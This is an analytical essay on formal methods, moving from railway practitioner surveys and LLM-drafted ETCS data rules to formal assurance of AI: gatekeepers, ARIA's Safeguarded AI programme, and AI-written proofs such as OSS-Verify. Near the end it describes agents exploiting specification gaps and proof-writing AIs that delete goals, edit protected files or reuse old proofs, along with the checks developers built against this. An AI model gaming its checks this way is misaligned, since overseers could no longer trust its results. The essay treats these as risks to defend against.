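*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) surveyed 216 people across many industries between August 2017 and March 2019. It recruited them through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists, newsletters and about 30 direct invitations. The paper estimates that these could have reached up to 20,000 people, so between 1% and 2% responded. Half of the respondents had used formal methods as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in academic roles; some had done both.

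Respondents rated each of seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Scalability, the methods' ability to cope with large and varied systems, ranked as the toughest, followed by skills and education. People with practical experience were more worried about scale than those without it, who were more worried about skills. Many of the inexperienced respondents were students, so their concern may reflect being beginners more than conditions in industry.

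The respondents who planned to use formal methods less were the closest thing in these surveys to a group of dissatisfied users. They considered deficient tools the biggest obstacle, which fits the ASTRail respondents' demand for maturity better than it fits the view that people mainly need more training.

Respondents from transport were among the most likely to call the obstacles tough. This is weak evidence about signalling, because the transport category is probably much wider than railways and interlocking tools can now handle layouts that earlier tools could not. It does count against the idea that transport engineers have found formal methods unusually easy.

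Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that people see formal methods as useful but hard to use. They did not ask about either directly, but inferred usefulness from respondents' intention to use the methods more, and difficulty from ratings of obstacles. The first inference is weaker. Respondents in every industry listed planned to increase their use, but saying so in a questionnaire doesn't commit them to doing it, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler acknowledge that people who had never used the methods might be biased towards saying they would try. They also found that people with more experience of a technique were more likely to want to use it again. This could mean that experience makes people like a technique, or that people who disliked it had left the mailing lists.

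Practitioners reported private interest as their strongest reason for using formal methods and regulators as a minor one. In railways, some customers have applied pressure that the standards do not. RATP required the B method for Line 14, and Network Rail demanded automatic checks of SSI data. An engineer who enjoys logic may well cite private interest even on a project where the customer insisted on formal methods.

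### What RATP's suppliers did

Tenders are often more reliable evidence than questionnaires because they record what companies did when a contract was at stake. RATP was perhaps the keenest customer for formal methods anywhere. Yet when it began renewing the Paris metro in the early 2000s, only Alstom and Siemens were using B, and RATP had to accept tenders based on any method that the bidder could show to be equivalent.

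A supplier that wanted to please RATP therefore had a good reason to learn B. Some offered SCADE or Petri nets instead. They may have judged that changing their whole process for one customer would cost too much, or that their own process was already safe enough. Bonvoisin counts only users of B, so other suppliers may have had formal methods of their own. But if any of them had routinely done full proofs, RATP would have had less need to buy proof tools for them.

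RATP provided a tool called Prover Certifier to Ansaldo, for the zone controller on line 3, and to Thales, for interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. The proofs had to fit around each supplier's usual way of developing software. An engineer from either company could later have truthfully reported in a survey that the team had used formal methods on an industrial railway project. The survey would not have recorded that the customer had supplied the tool or that the company had developed the software in its usual way.

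### Had the skills shortage ended?

In 2016, a year before the ASTRail questionnaire, Bonvoisin announced "the end of the skill issue". Until the mid-2000s, RATP had found it rather difficult to recruit people who knew formal methods. By 2016, Bonvoisin wrote, many universities around the world were teaching them, the tools were easier to master, and specialist companies such as CLEARSY, Systerel and Prover Technology could provide experts. RATP also had a steady flow of work, and its engineers could use the same PERF tools on one system after another.

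The surveys seem to contradict this. X2Rail-2 found that the learning curve was the main obstacle, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents ranked skills second out of seven. Gleirscher and Marmsoler add that their findings agree closely with those of a 1993 survey, which would mean the barriers had changed little in a quarter of a century.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because RATP and the survey respondents were describing different problems. RATP needed a small number of specialists and could hire them or pay a company that employed them. The X2Rail-2 respondents were thinking about ordinary signalling engineers, most of whom will never work for a firm like CLEARSY. RATP could therefore have enough experts even though the industry as a whole found formal methods too difficult.

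RATP's solution also depends on its size. At Siemens, someone could become a B expert with one year of experience, which is a modest investment for a company with several B projects waiting. A railway that replaces one interlocking every few years would pay for that year and then have no work for the expert. It could hire a specialist firm instead, but it would still need someone who could judge whether the firm had proved the right things.

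The claim about universities is also doubtful. Ter Beek and colleagues point out that the main international guidelines for computer science degrees, issued in 2023, divide the essential material into 17 areas and include formal methods only as elective topics in two of them. They are campaigning to change this, so they have an interest in making formal methods look neglected, but anyone can check the guidelines. Even if courses are widely available, most graduates may not take them.

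### Language models and the skills barrier

These seem to be the most recent surveys of railway practitioners. In the 2026 history, ter Beek and colleagues still describe the Shift2Rail questionnaires as recent, although ASTRail's dates from 2017. All the answers therefore predate large language models, which can write formal rules and explain failed proofs in plain English. If these models now do much of the work that once required specialists, the surveys' most important finding about barriers may be out of date.

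The best railway evidence comes from CLEARSY. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a project in which the language model Claude wrote rules for checking the data of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard train protection system for main lines in Europe. This data includes speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, which are devices between the rails that send information to passing trains.

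The model wrote 82 rules in the mathematical language of B, and much of the software that converts the data. CLEARSY's solver then calculated whether the data satisfied the rules. The company requires a person to review everything the model writes. Lecomte and Germain list 147 rules in the ETCS specifications they considered. Only 43 of these can be checked from the track data they had, and the model had written 22 of those, about half of the checkable rules and 15% of the full list. The model's other 60 rules came from engineering practice or checked that the data was consistent.

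One rule requires two balises in the same group, on the same stretch of track, to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so the rule is:

distance ≥ 500

If the model omits the conversion and writes 5, the rule is still valid B, and the solver will run it without reporting an error. Correct data will pass, but so will two balises only 3 metres apart, because 300 is more than 5. The solver cannot detect the mistake because it has no independent information about what the specification requires. Somebody has to notice the wrong number or test the rule on data that should fail.

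CLEARSY had run the first 42 rules on a set of data with deliberate errors. This tests a rule only if the data contains an error that the rule should catch. The company had also run three rules on a realistic database from its train simulator and was preparing to run all 82 on three such databases. Its tools had already rejected one scenario from the language model that was correctly written but broke the operating rules. That one case shows that the model makes plausible mistakes and that automatic checks can catch some of them.

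Lecomte and Germain call the paper a progress report and are keeping the quantitative results for a later one. The paper shows that a language model can draft a large set of B rules for railway data, which is impressive because railway engineers find the notation intimidating. But CLEARSY has specialised in B for decades, so the reviewers were among the people who least needed help, and the paper doesn't establish that people with less training could have produced a reliable set. Lecomte and Germain argue that formal rules should remain the final authority, which is a sensible principle even though CLEARSY benefits from it because it sells the solver.

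How much a language model lowers the skills barrier depends on which part of the work it does. The 2026 history suggests that models could propose invariants. A model might, for instance, supply the missing fact that caused the false alarm in Morley's SSI example. If the suggestion were wrong, the prover would fail to prove it, and the engineer would only lose some time.

Translating a written requirement into mathematics is riskier. If the model mistranslates the requirement, the prover may correctly prove the wrong statement, and people may then trust it more than they would an untested draft. Translation can also take most of the engineers' effort, as it did on the Canarsie line, so automating it could save the most work, but it is also the step that tools are least able to check.

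ter Beek and colleagues cite research in which people trusted a model's advice even when it contained errors and inconsistencies. They also cite evidence that models struggle to build formal models in specialised fields, though models are improving quickly and such results soon go out of date. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but that could make reviewers less careful, since it is hard to stay alert for an error that appears once in a thousand rules.

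Language models may help most with reading formal rules rather than writing them. A signalling engineer who cannot follow a page of set theory could ask for a description in plain English, or for three track layouts that the rule would reject. The engineer could then judge whether those layouts are unsafe, which takes knowledge of railways, not logic. The solver could confirm that the rule rejects them, so the engineer would not have to take the model's explanation on trust. Ter Beek and colleagues expect better communication of this kind between railway engineers and formal methods specialists, but they do not report measurements.

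Older methods also get around the skills barrier. SafeCap's developers wrote the safety properties once and hid the mathematics from the engineers who use the tool. The ETCS rules could work the same way, because the specifications are the same for every line and, as Lecomte and Germain note, a company has to formalise them only once. A railway that buys a finished set of rules needs few people who can write B, whether a person or a language model wrote the rules.

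CLEARSY could settle much of this with a fairly simple trial. It could ask signalling engineers with no training in B to write the same rules with a language model, then count the mistakes that both the engineers and the solver missed. If its own experts miss about as many, the learning curve that worried X2Rail-2's respondents would matter much less.

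## What the record implies for formal assurance of AI

CLEARSY used a language model to help check railway data. Some researchers want to do the reverse and use formal methods to show that AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings could behave. A safety specification states what must not happen. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

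CLEARSY's proof for the Flushing line had much the same structure. Its world model was a list of assumptions about trains, equipment and operating procedures. The proposal would extend this approach to software that nobody wrote line by line.

### How a gatekeeper works

Suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never go above 90°C. The world model has two rules. In any one minute the heater raises the temperature by at most 2 degrees, and the temperature never rises while the heater is off. The specification is:

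temperature ≤ 90

Proving anything about the AI system's own decisions could be very hard. Engineers can avoid this by putting a small program, a gatekeeper, between the AI system and the heater. Once a minute the AI system may ask for heat, and the gatekeeper allows it only if:

temperature + 2 ≤ 90

The proof has two cases. If the gatekeeper allows heat, the temperature rises by at most 2°C over the next minute, to no more than 90°C. If it blocks heat, the temperature does not rise. A tank that starts at or below 90°C therefore stays at or below 90°C, whatever requests the AI system sends.

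The guarantee depends on the two rules about the heater. If someone fits a more powerful heater that adds 3 degrees a minute, the gatekeeper will still allow heat at 88°C and the tank will reach 91°C, even though the proof about the gatekeeper remains correct.

Adding probabilities makes the world model more realistic but leaves this difficulty in place, because the engineers still have to find the probabilities that the verifier uses in its calculations. Suppose they can say only that a rise of more than 2 degrees has a probability of at most one in a million in any given minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of at least one such rise in a year is at most about 53%. To lower that bound to one in a thousand, the probability per minute would have to be below about two in a billion. By the statistical rule used for Line 14, establishing that from experience alone would take about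 3,000 years of trouble-free running with one tank.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

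*Safeguarded AI*, the current programme thesis, written in May 2026 by Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for a change of plan. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training models to building tools for formal modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme will finish at the end of 2027.

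In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said it would more likely than not have chosen no team for the cancelled phase. It expected many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to fund to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

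This is a reasonable response to events, but it changes what success would mean. The original plan was to use proof to control AI, while most of the current work uses AI to prove things about other software. If ARIA's teams verify a phone's operating system, that will be useful, but it won't show that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of an AI model. The projects on containing agents are closer to the original plan.

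ARIA draws its evidence that formal methods can succeed from outside the railways. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme whose verified components held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. These components included the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system. Ammann's reading list adds CompCert, a formally verified compiler. Railway signalling appears only once, in a long list of possible applications.

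Doubts about Line 14 therefore do not directly undermine ARIA's argument, and HACMS is in one respect better evidence. Skilled people tried to break the system, whereas a metro can run for years without meeting the conditions that would expose a fault. But the selection problem remains. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, is the first author of the paper Ammann cites for HACMS. Like Bonvoisin with RATP, Fisher is well placed to describe the programme and has an interest in its reputation.

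### Proofs about trained networks

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, or parameters, come from training. Researchers can prove facts about one without knowing why training produced those parameters. Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Its input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and it calculates:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

output = a + b

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method tracks the range of each value. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so this method gives the output a range of 0 to 2, which is too loose to prove the property. It doesn't account for the fact that *a* and *b* cannot both be positive. Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* fixes this. If *x* is at least 0, then *b* is 0, and if *x* is below 0, then *a* is 0, so the output is at most 1 in both cases.

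Many leading tools combine these two steps. In the worst case, each such unit in the network doubles the number of cases, the same growth that stopped model checkers from handling large interlockings.

Researchers compare their tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 individual problems.

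| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |
| Small image classifiers called vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | The output stays close to that of a simpler model |
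| Predictor of settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to one or more pixels |

The VGGNet problems date from 2022, so the largest network in 2026 was no bigger than the largest four years earlier. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many.

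The difference is in scope as well as size, because a proof about an image classifier usually covers only a single picture. A proof that tiny changes cannot alter the label of one photograph of a cat does not apply to the next photograph. Researchers also have no formula for "the picture shows a cat", so they prove that the label stays the same without proving that it is correct.

The problems were also selected. For the vision transformers, researchers removed the pictures that a standard method could easily verify and those for which an attack had already found a counterexample. The remaining problems are good for comparing tools, but the share a tool solves does not measure the share of pictures on which the network is reliable. The researchers had also made the transformers shallow and narrow because full-sized ones are hard to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary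 test pictures correctly.

The taxiing controller shows what a world model can look like in practice. The real controller would take camera images as input, and nobody can specify the set of all images a camera might capture on a runway. The researchers therefore attached a second neural network, which generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the environment. A tool can then prove something about the controller's behavior on every image the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce an image of a wet taxiway at dusk, the proof does not cover that case, and there is no simple way to list all the missing cases.

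Computers also round numbers, while many verification tools assume exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues describe how, because of this mismatch, one tool could prove under earlier rules that a property held while another submitted a counterexample that broke it by a tiny amount. In principle, the judges could accept both. The 2026 rules are stricter, but they still define a valid counterexample by what one particular version of the software calculates. SACEM's engineers had dealt with a similar gap between a program and its machine by inventing the coded processor.

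Even in this competition, "verified" has more than one meaning, because some tools can use statistical methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, which came twelfth, can report that a property holds after sampling the network, and its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. The railway surveys had a similar problem when respondents counted simulation packages as formal tools.

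### Proofs about the software around a model

An AI model runs inside a lot of ordinary software, which engineers can verify by more familiar methods. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company SF-Tensor is writing a formal description of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors, because it wants to prove that the short programs that do a network's arithmetic are correct. Such proofs would rule out one source of faults, but they would not remove a model's harmful tendencies.

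Software that limits what a model can do matters more for safety. *Keel* (2026) is a good example of a small checking program, although it isn't specific to AI. Linux lets users load short programs into the core of the operating system, where a bad one could crash the machine. Under the scheme *Keel* supports, each program comes with a certificate, a proof of its safety that the machine can check before running it. The check doesn't depend on trusting the person or AI system that wrote the program.

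Keel's developers proved that their checker handles every possible certificate safely. They then gave the same 64 million or so altered certificates to Keel and to an existing, unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The other checker failed in several ways, and a certificate of only 180 bytes could make it read from an invalid address. Keel's developers ran the test themselves, but both programs had the same job. No railway showcase offers such a direct comparison between software developed with and without proof.

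### Proofs written by AI

AI has made the most visible progress in writing proofs about conventional programs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal. The verification took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. People supplied a trusted collection of mathematical facts and the contracts stating what the library's functions must do. The developers denied the AI access to an existing reference proof. The system also verified another library, which had no earlier proof, against a published internet standard.

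These proofs can expose real mistakes. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug in code for SHA-3, a standard family of functions for scrambling data. The code returns its output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program requested output that ended partway through a block and then requested more, the code wrote the next full blocks over bytes it had just produced. The bug did not affect programs that requested all their output at once. The AI agent could not complete the proof for requests that began partway through a block, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line correction.

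AI can write both proofs and verification tools. Two people spent two months using Anthropic's Claude Code to build vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 neural network verification competition. The competition's scoring offers some protection against unreliable tools, since a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one gains ten. But when a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the judges can detect the error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

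Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work, called OSS-Verify, with the company Theorem.

### Is the world too messy?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that people can rarely represent the real world in a form a theorem prover can use. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, an AI system would seldom have accurate enough information about the starting conditions to support a strong guarantee. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of proof for AI safety have mostly dismissed limitations that engineers have understood for decades.

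Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, so proving that a new molecule is harmless to people would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Developers who offered verified software instead of generally capable AI would also struggle to compete.

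Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this. They write that a world model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. It can also be deliberately pessimistic. The engineers in the heater example needed only a limit on how quickly the temperature could rise, not a theory of heat. Railways have worked this way for decades. Engineers design an interlocking for the longest stopping distance they consider possible, rather than trying to predict a driver's behaviour.

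However, pessimistic assumptions can make a system too restrictive to be useful. If the engineers knew only that the heater could add up to 60 degrees in a minute, the gatekeeper would have to block all heating above 30°C, leaving the tank safe but probably useless. Railway engineers can set a useful limit because they can measure brakes and keep most other things off the track. For a new molecule in a human body, the only safe assumption may be that it could do almost anything, and a gatekeeper with that world model would approve nothing.

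Supporters of provable safety also reply that the slow adoption of formal methods is a poor guide to their future, because earlier engineers lacked AI systems that were good at mathematics and did not face attackers equipped with them. This is a strong answer to complaints about cost, but a weaker one to Dickson, whose objection concerns what people know about the world rather than how easily they can reason from it.

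### Where the railway comparison holds

The conditions that helped railway engineers still exist for some parts of an AI system. The table compares a small gatekeeper with a general-purpose model.

| Condition on railways | Small gatekeeper | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The program is short | Yes, if engineers keep it simple | No, its behaviour depends on a vast number of trained parameters |
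| It works through its steps in order | Usually | One answer may, but an agent also deals with other software and people |
| Engineers can write down the safety rule | Yes, for limits on things like temperature or access to files | Only for narrow properties |
| The setting is enclosed | Depends on what it controls | No, users can ask for almost anything |
| Stopping is safe | Often | Sometimes, but stopping halfway through a task can do damage |

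Suppose a company lets an AI agent write software but wants to keep it away from payroll records. It gives the agent one folder and sets this rule for every file *f* that the agent changes:

f ∈ project

The symbol ∈ means that the file is in the project folder. This rule is as plain as the rule for two signals facing each other across a single track. Engineers could prove that the part of the operating system that handles file requests enforces it. The proof would hold however clever the agent was, as long as the agent had no other way to change a file.

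The agent could still write a payment program with a hidden flaw and save it in the project folder, where it is allowed to write. If an employee installed it a week later, the company would lose money even though the gatekeeper had followed its rule. To prevent this, the company would need a rule such as "never write code that harms the customer", which requires a definition of harm and a way to predict it.

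Most of the dangers that train protection software handles involve a moving train, so an emergency brake can protect against many different faults. The effects of an AI system don't all pass through one point where they could be stopped. A model's advice can do harm long after the conversation has ended, when someone makes a decision based on it.

AI also adds a difficulty that signalling engineers rarely had to consider, because an agent under pressure to complete a task might search for gaps in its specification. On Line 14, a mistake in the specification mattered only if events happened to expose it. Developers of proof-writing systems already plan for this kind of behaviour. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes automatic checks for an AI that removes the statements it has to prove, edits protected files or recovers an old proof from the project's history.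 In OSS-Verify, the AI could have stopped a program from crashing by making it do almost nothing, so the developers penalised, logged and audited changes to the code.

### What cheap proof changes

The strongest reply to this comparison is that AI has made proofs cheaper. Railways limited formal methods to their most critical functions because the work needed rare experts and a lot of time. If an AI system can write proofs for a few hundred dollars, engineers could verify far more software, including programs that are too large or change too often for the old methods.

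*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that proofs suit language models unusually well, because the proof checker rejects any nonsense a model writes and the model tries again. The user has to trust only the checker, a small program. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of formal verification and open it to people without specialist training. Galois works in formal methods and would benefit from wider demand, but the recent results support much of its case. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) goes further and calls machine-checked proof essential to productivity at the speed AI now works. That conclusion comes from one formal methods specialist who worked alone with AI and does not claim to be typical.

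How much work AI could save on a project depends on how the project's time was spent. On the Canarsie line, refinement and interactive proof took 18 of the 55 person-months reported, so an AI that did both without human labor would have saved about one third of the work. The seL4 microkernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, so fully automating verification would have saved up to 91% of the work. Automating proof therefore helps most where proof was the largest part of the work, which was no longer the case in Siemens's later metro projects.

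The labour barrier is clearly falling. The skills barrier is falling for people who write proofs, though less for those who decide what to prove. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that the bottleneck has moved from "how to prove" to "what to prove". Kleppmann also expects specifications to become the main challenge, and Ammann writes that trust will increasingly rest on specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Supporters and critics of formal verification for AI agree on this more than their disputes suggest.

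AI can help write specifications too. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to read the code and documentation of 29 libraries and work out the rules for using each one correctly. The agents used temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "nobody reads a file before opening it", to write the rules about the order of calls. People then checked the results by hand. This is a promising way to find rules that already exist in documents. It would not have helped with La Milesse if the AI had made the same assumption about the points as the staff. An independent AI reviewer might well have read the plans more carefully and noticed the exception, since it would not have been tired or bored, but it could not have supplied information that the plans lacked.

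A world model has to agree with the world, and proof cannot establish that, though experiments can help. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian report on Anthropic's work, describes a second project that used AI to write an interpreter for part of Python and to prove that it followed a formal description of Python's behavior. To compare the interpreter with standard Python, the developers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining disagreements, about 850, all came from known unusual cases.

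That method is excellent for checking a description of Python, because Python is itself a program that anyone can run millions of times. Nobody can repeat emergency braking on wet rails that often, let alone an AI system's effects on an election. AI can analyse existing measurements and suggest which ones to collect next, but somebody still has to collect them.

Making proofs cheaper also does not ensure that people will want them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives three reasons why verification is not more common: the tools are missing, using them is costly, and people may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI helps with the first two, but AI developers may not face a customer as powerful as Network Rail, whose demands brought SSI checks into use.

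### Questions for an AI showcase

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends judging formal evidence by whether its proofs are sound, its tools are qualified and its verified model matches the real system. It also asks for traceable assumptions and coverage of the critical properties. The history of railway showcases suggests asking about the people and the selection behind a result as well:

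1. What did the team prove?
2. How much of the system does the proof cover?
3. Which assumptions does it rely on?
4. Who reports the result, and what can outsiders check?
5. How many attempts did the team make?
6. Has anyone else repeated the work?

OSS-Verify is a good result to test them on, because Anthropic has published a lot about it and others have examined it. Each proof begins with a fuzz harness, a short program that passes random data to a library to try to make it crash. The team compiled each harness and its library into one program. Claude then proved that the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check, for every input under 64 megabytes. Rocq, an established proof checker, verified the proofs, which come to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET.

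No amount of testing could cover all those inputs, and the attempt to prove the programs correct exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing would be unlikely to try. But a program can give the wrong answer without crashing, and the proofs rule that out only where a harness checks the answer, for instance by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. The proofs are also about conventional software, so they are evidence of what AI can prove and do not show that anyone can prove an AI model safe.

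Coverage is the weakest point. The 239 proofs cover 239 harnesses, and a harness usually calls the library in one fixed way. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented library that returns a file in pieces. Suppose the file has 64 bytes and a program requests 40, then 40 more. Only 24 are left, but the library compares the second request with the size of the whole file and copies 40 anyway, so it reads 16 bytes past the end. A harness that reads only once will never trigger this mistake, so its proof is correct even though the library is unsafe for an ordinary user.

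Lim and colleagues are promoting a rival kind of harness, and their example does not show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug. The mistake in the SHA-3 code shows that the danger is real, since that code also worked for a single request and failed for several. Calling a library "verified" because one harness is proved would be like calling a railway verified because its zone controller is. The harness Lim and colleagues propose would try every permitted sequence of calls, which would give a much stronger guarantee but be considerably harder to prove.

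The assumptions behind Claude's proofs are clearer than those in most railway showcases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists a model of Linux, a fixed memory budget and a program that does one thing at a time. The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, while most desktop computers and servers use other designs. A library compiled for one of those designs consists of different machine instructions, so the proofs do not strictly apply to it. They are still good evidence about the source code, because the compiled programs included checks for memory errors and Claude proved that those checks never fail.

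Anthropic reports the result and sells the model that produced it, much as Matra reported on its own software for Line 14. But outsiders can check some of Anthropic's work themselves, and railway suppliers have rarely offered anything comparable. According to EconoTimes, the company is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with previously unpublished parts of the system that users have to trust. Anyone can run those proofs through Rocq and then read only the specification and the models of the processor and operating system, which are far shorter than the proofs.

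Claude also fixed bugs in some libraries and then proved the corrected versions. Users of those libraries benefit only after installing the correction.

The number of attempts matters because 239 successes would be a rate of 80% out of 300 attempts but 24% out of 1,000. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, which lets other researchers look for a pattern in the failures. This is a marked improvement on the railway literature, where failed projects almost never appear. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) sets another good example by reporting that a large verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, although it did find some incorrect results and documentation errors.

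Other teams have started similar work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86, a processor design that is much more common than the one in Anthropic's result and harder to model. The proof supports the idea that AI and experts can now verify compiled programs, but it does not repeat Anthropic's result because it covers a different program on a different processor.

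Outside examination has been valuable for other showcases. When a verification project announced that it was proving the core of SP1 Hypercube, a system for certifying that a program ran correctly, Gunton worked out which parts the proofs covered and described gaps found later. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests of a verified compression program that revealed a memory error in the software that Lean, the proof system, needs to run. In a more hostile exchange, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in libraries from a company known for verified cryptography. It gives only one side of the dispute, and a flaw in a company's library need not be in the part the company proved.

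Rerunning Rocq on Anthropic's published proofs would confirm only that they are valid. To test whether the method works for anyone else, another team would need to try the full set of specifications, including the ones Claude failed to prove, with a different model and publish every outcome.
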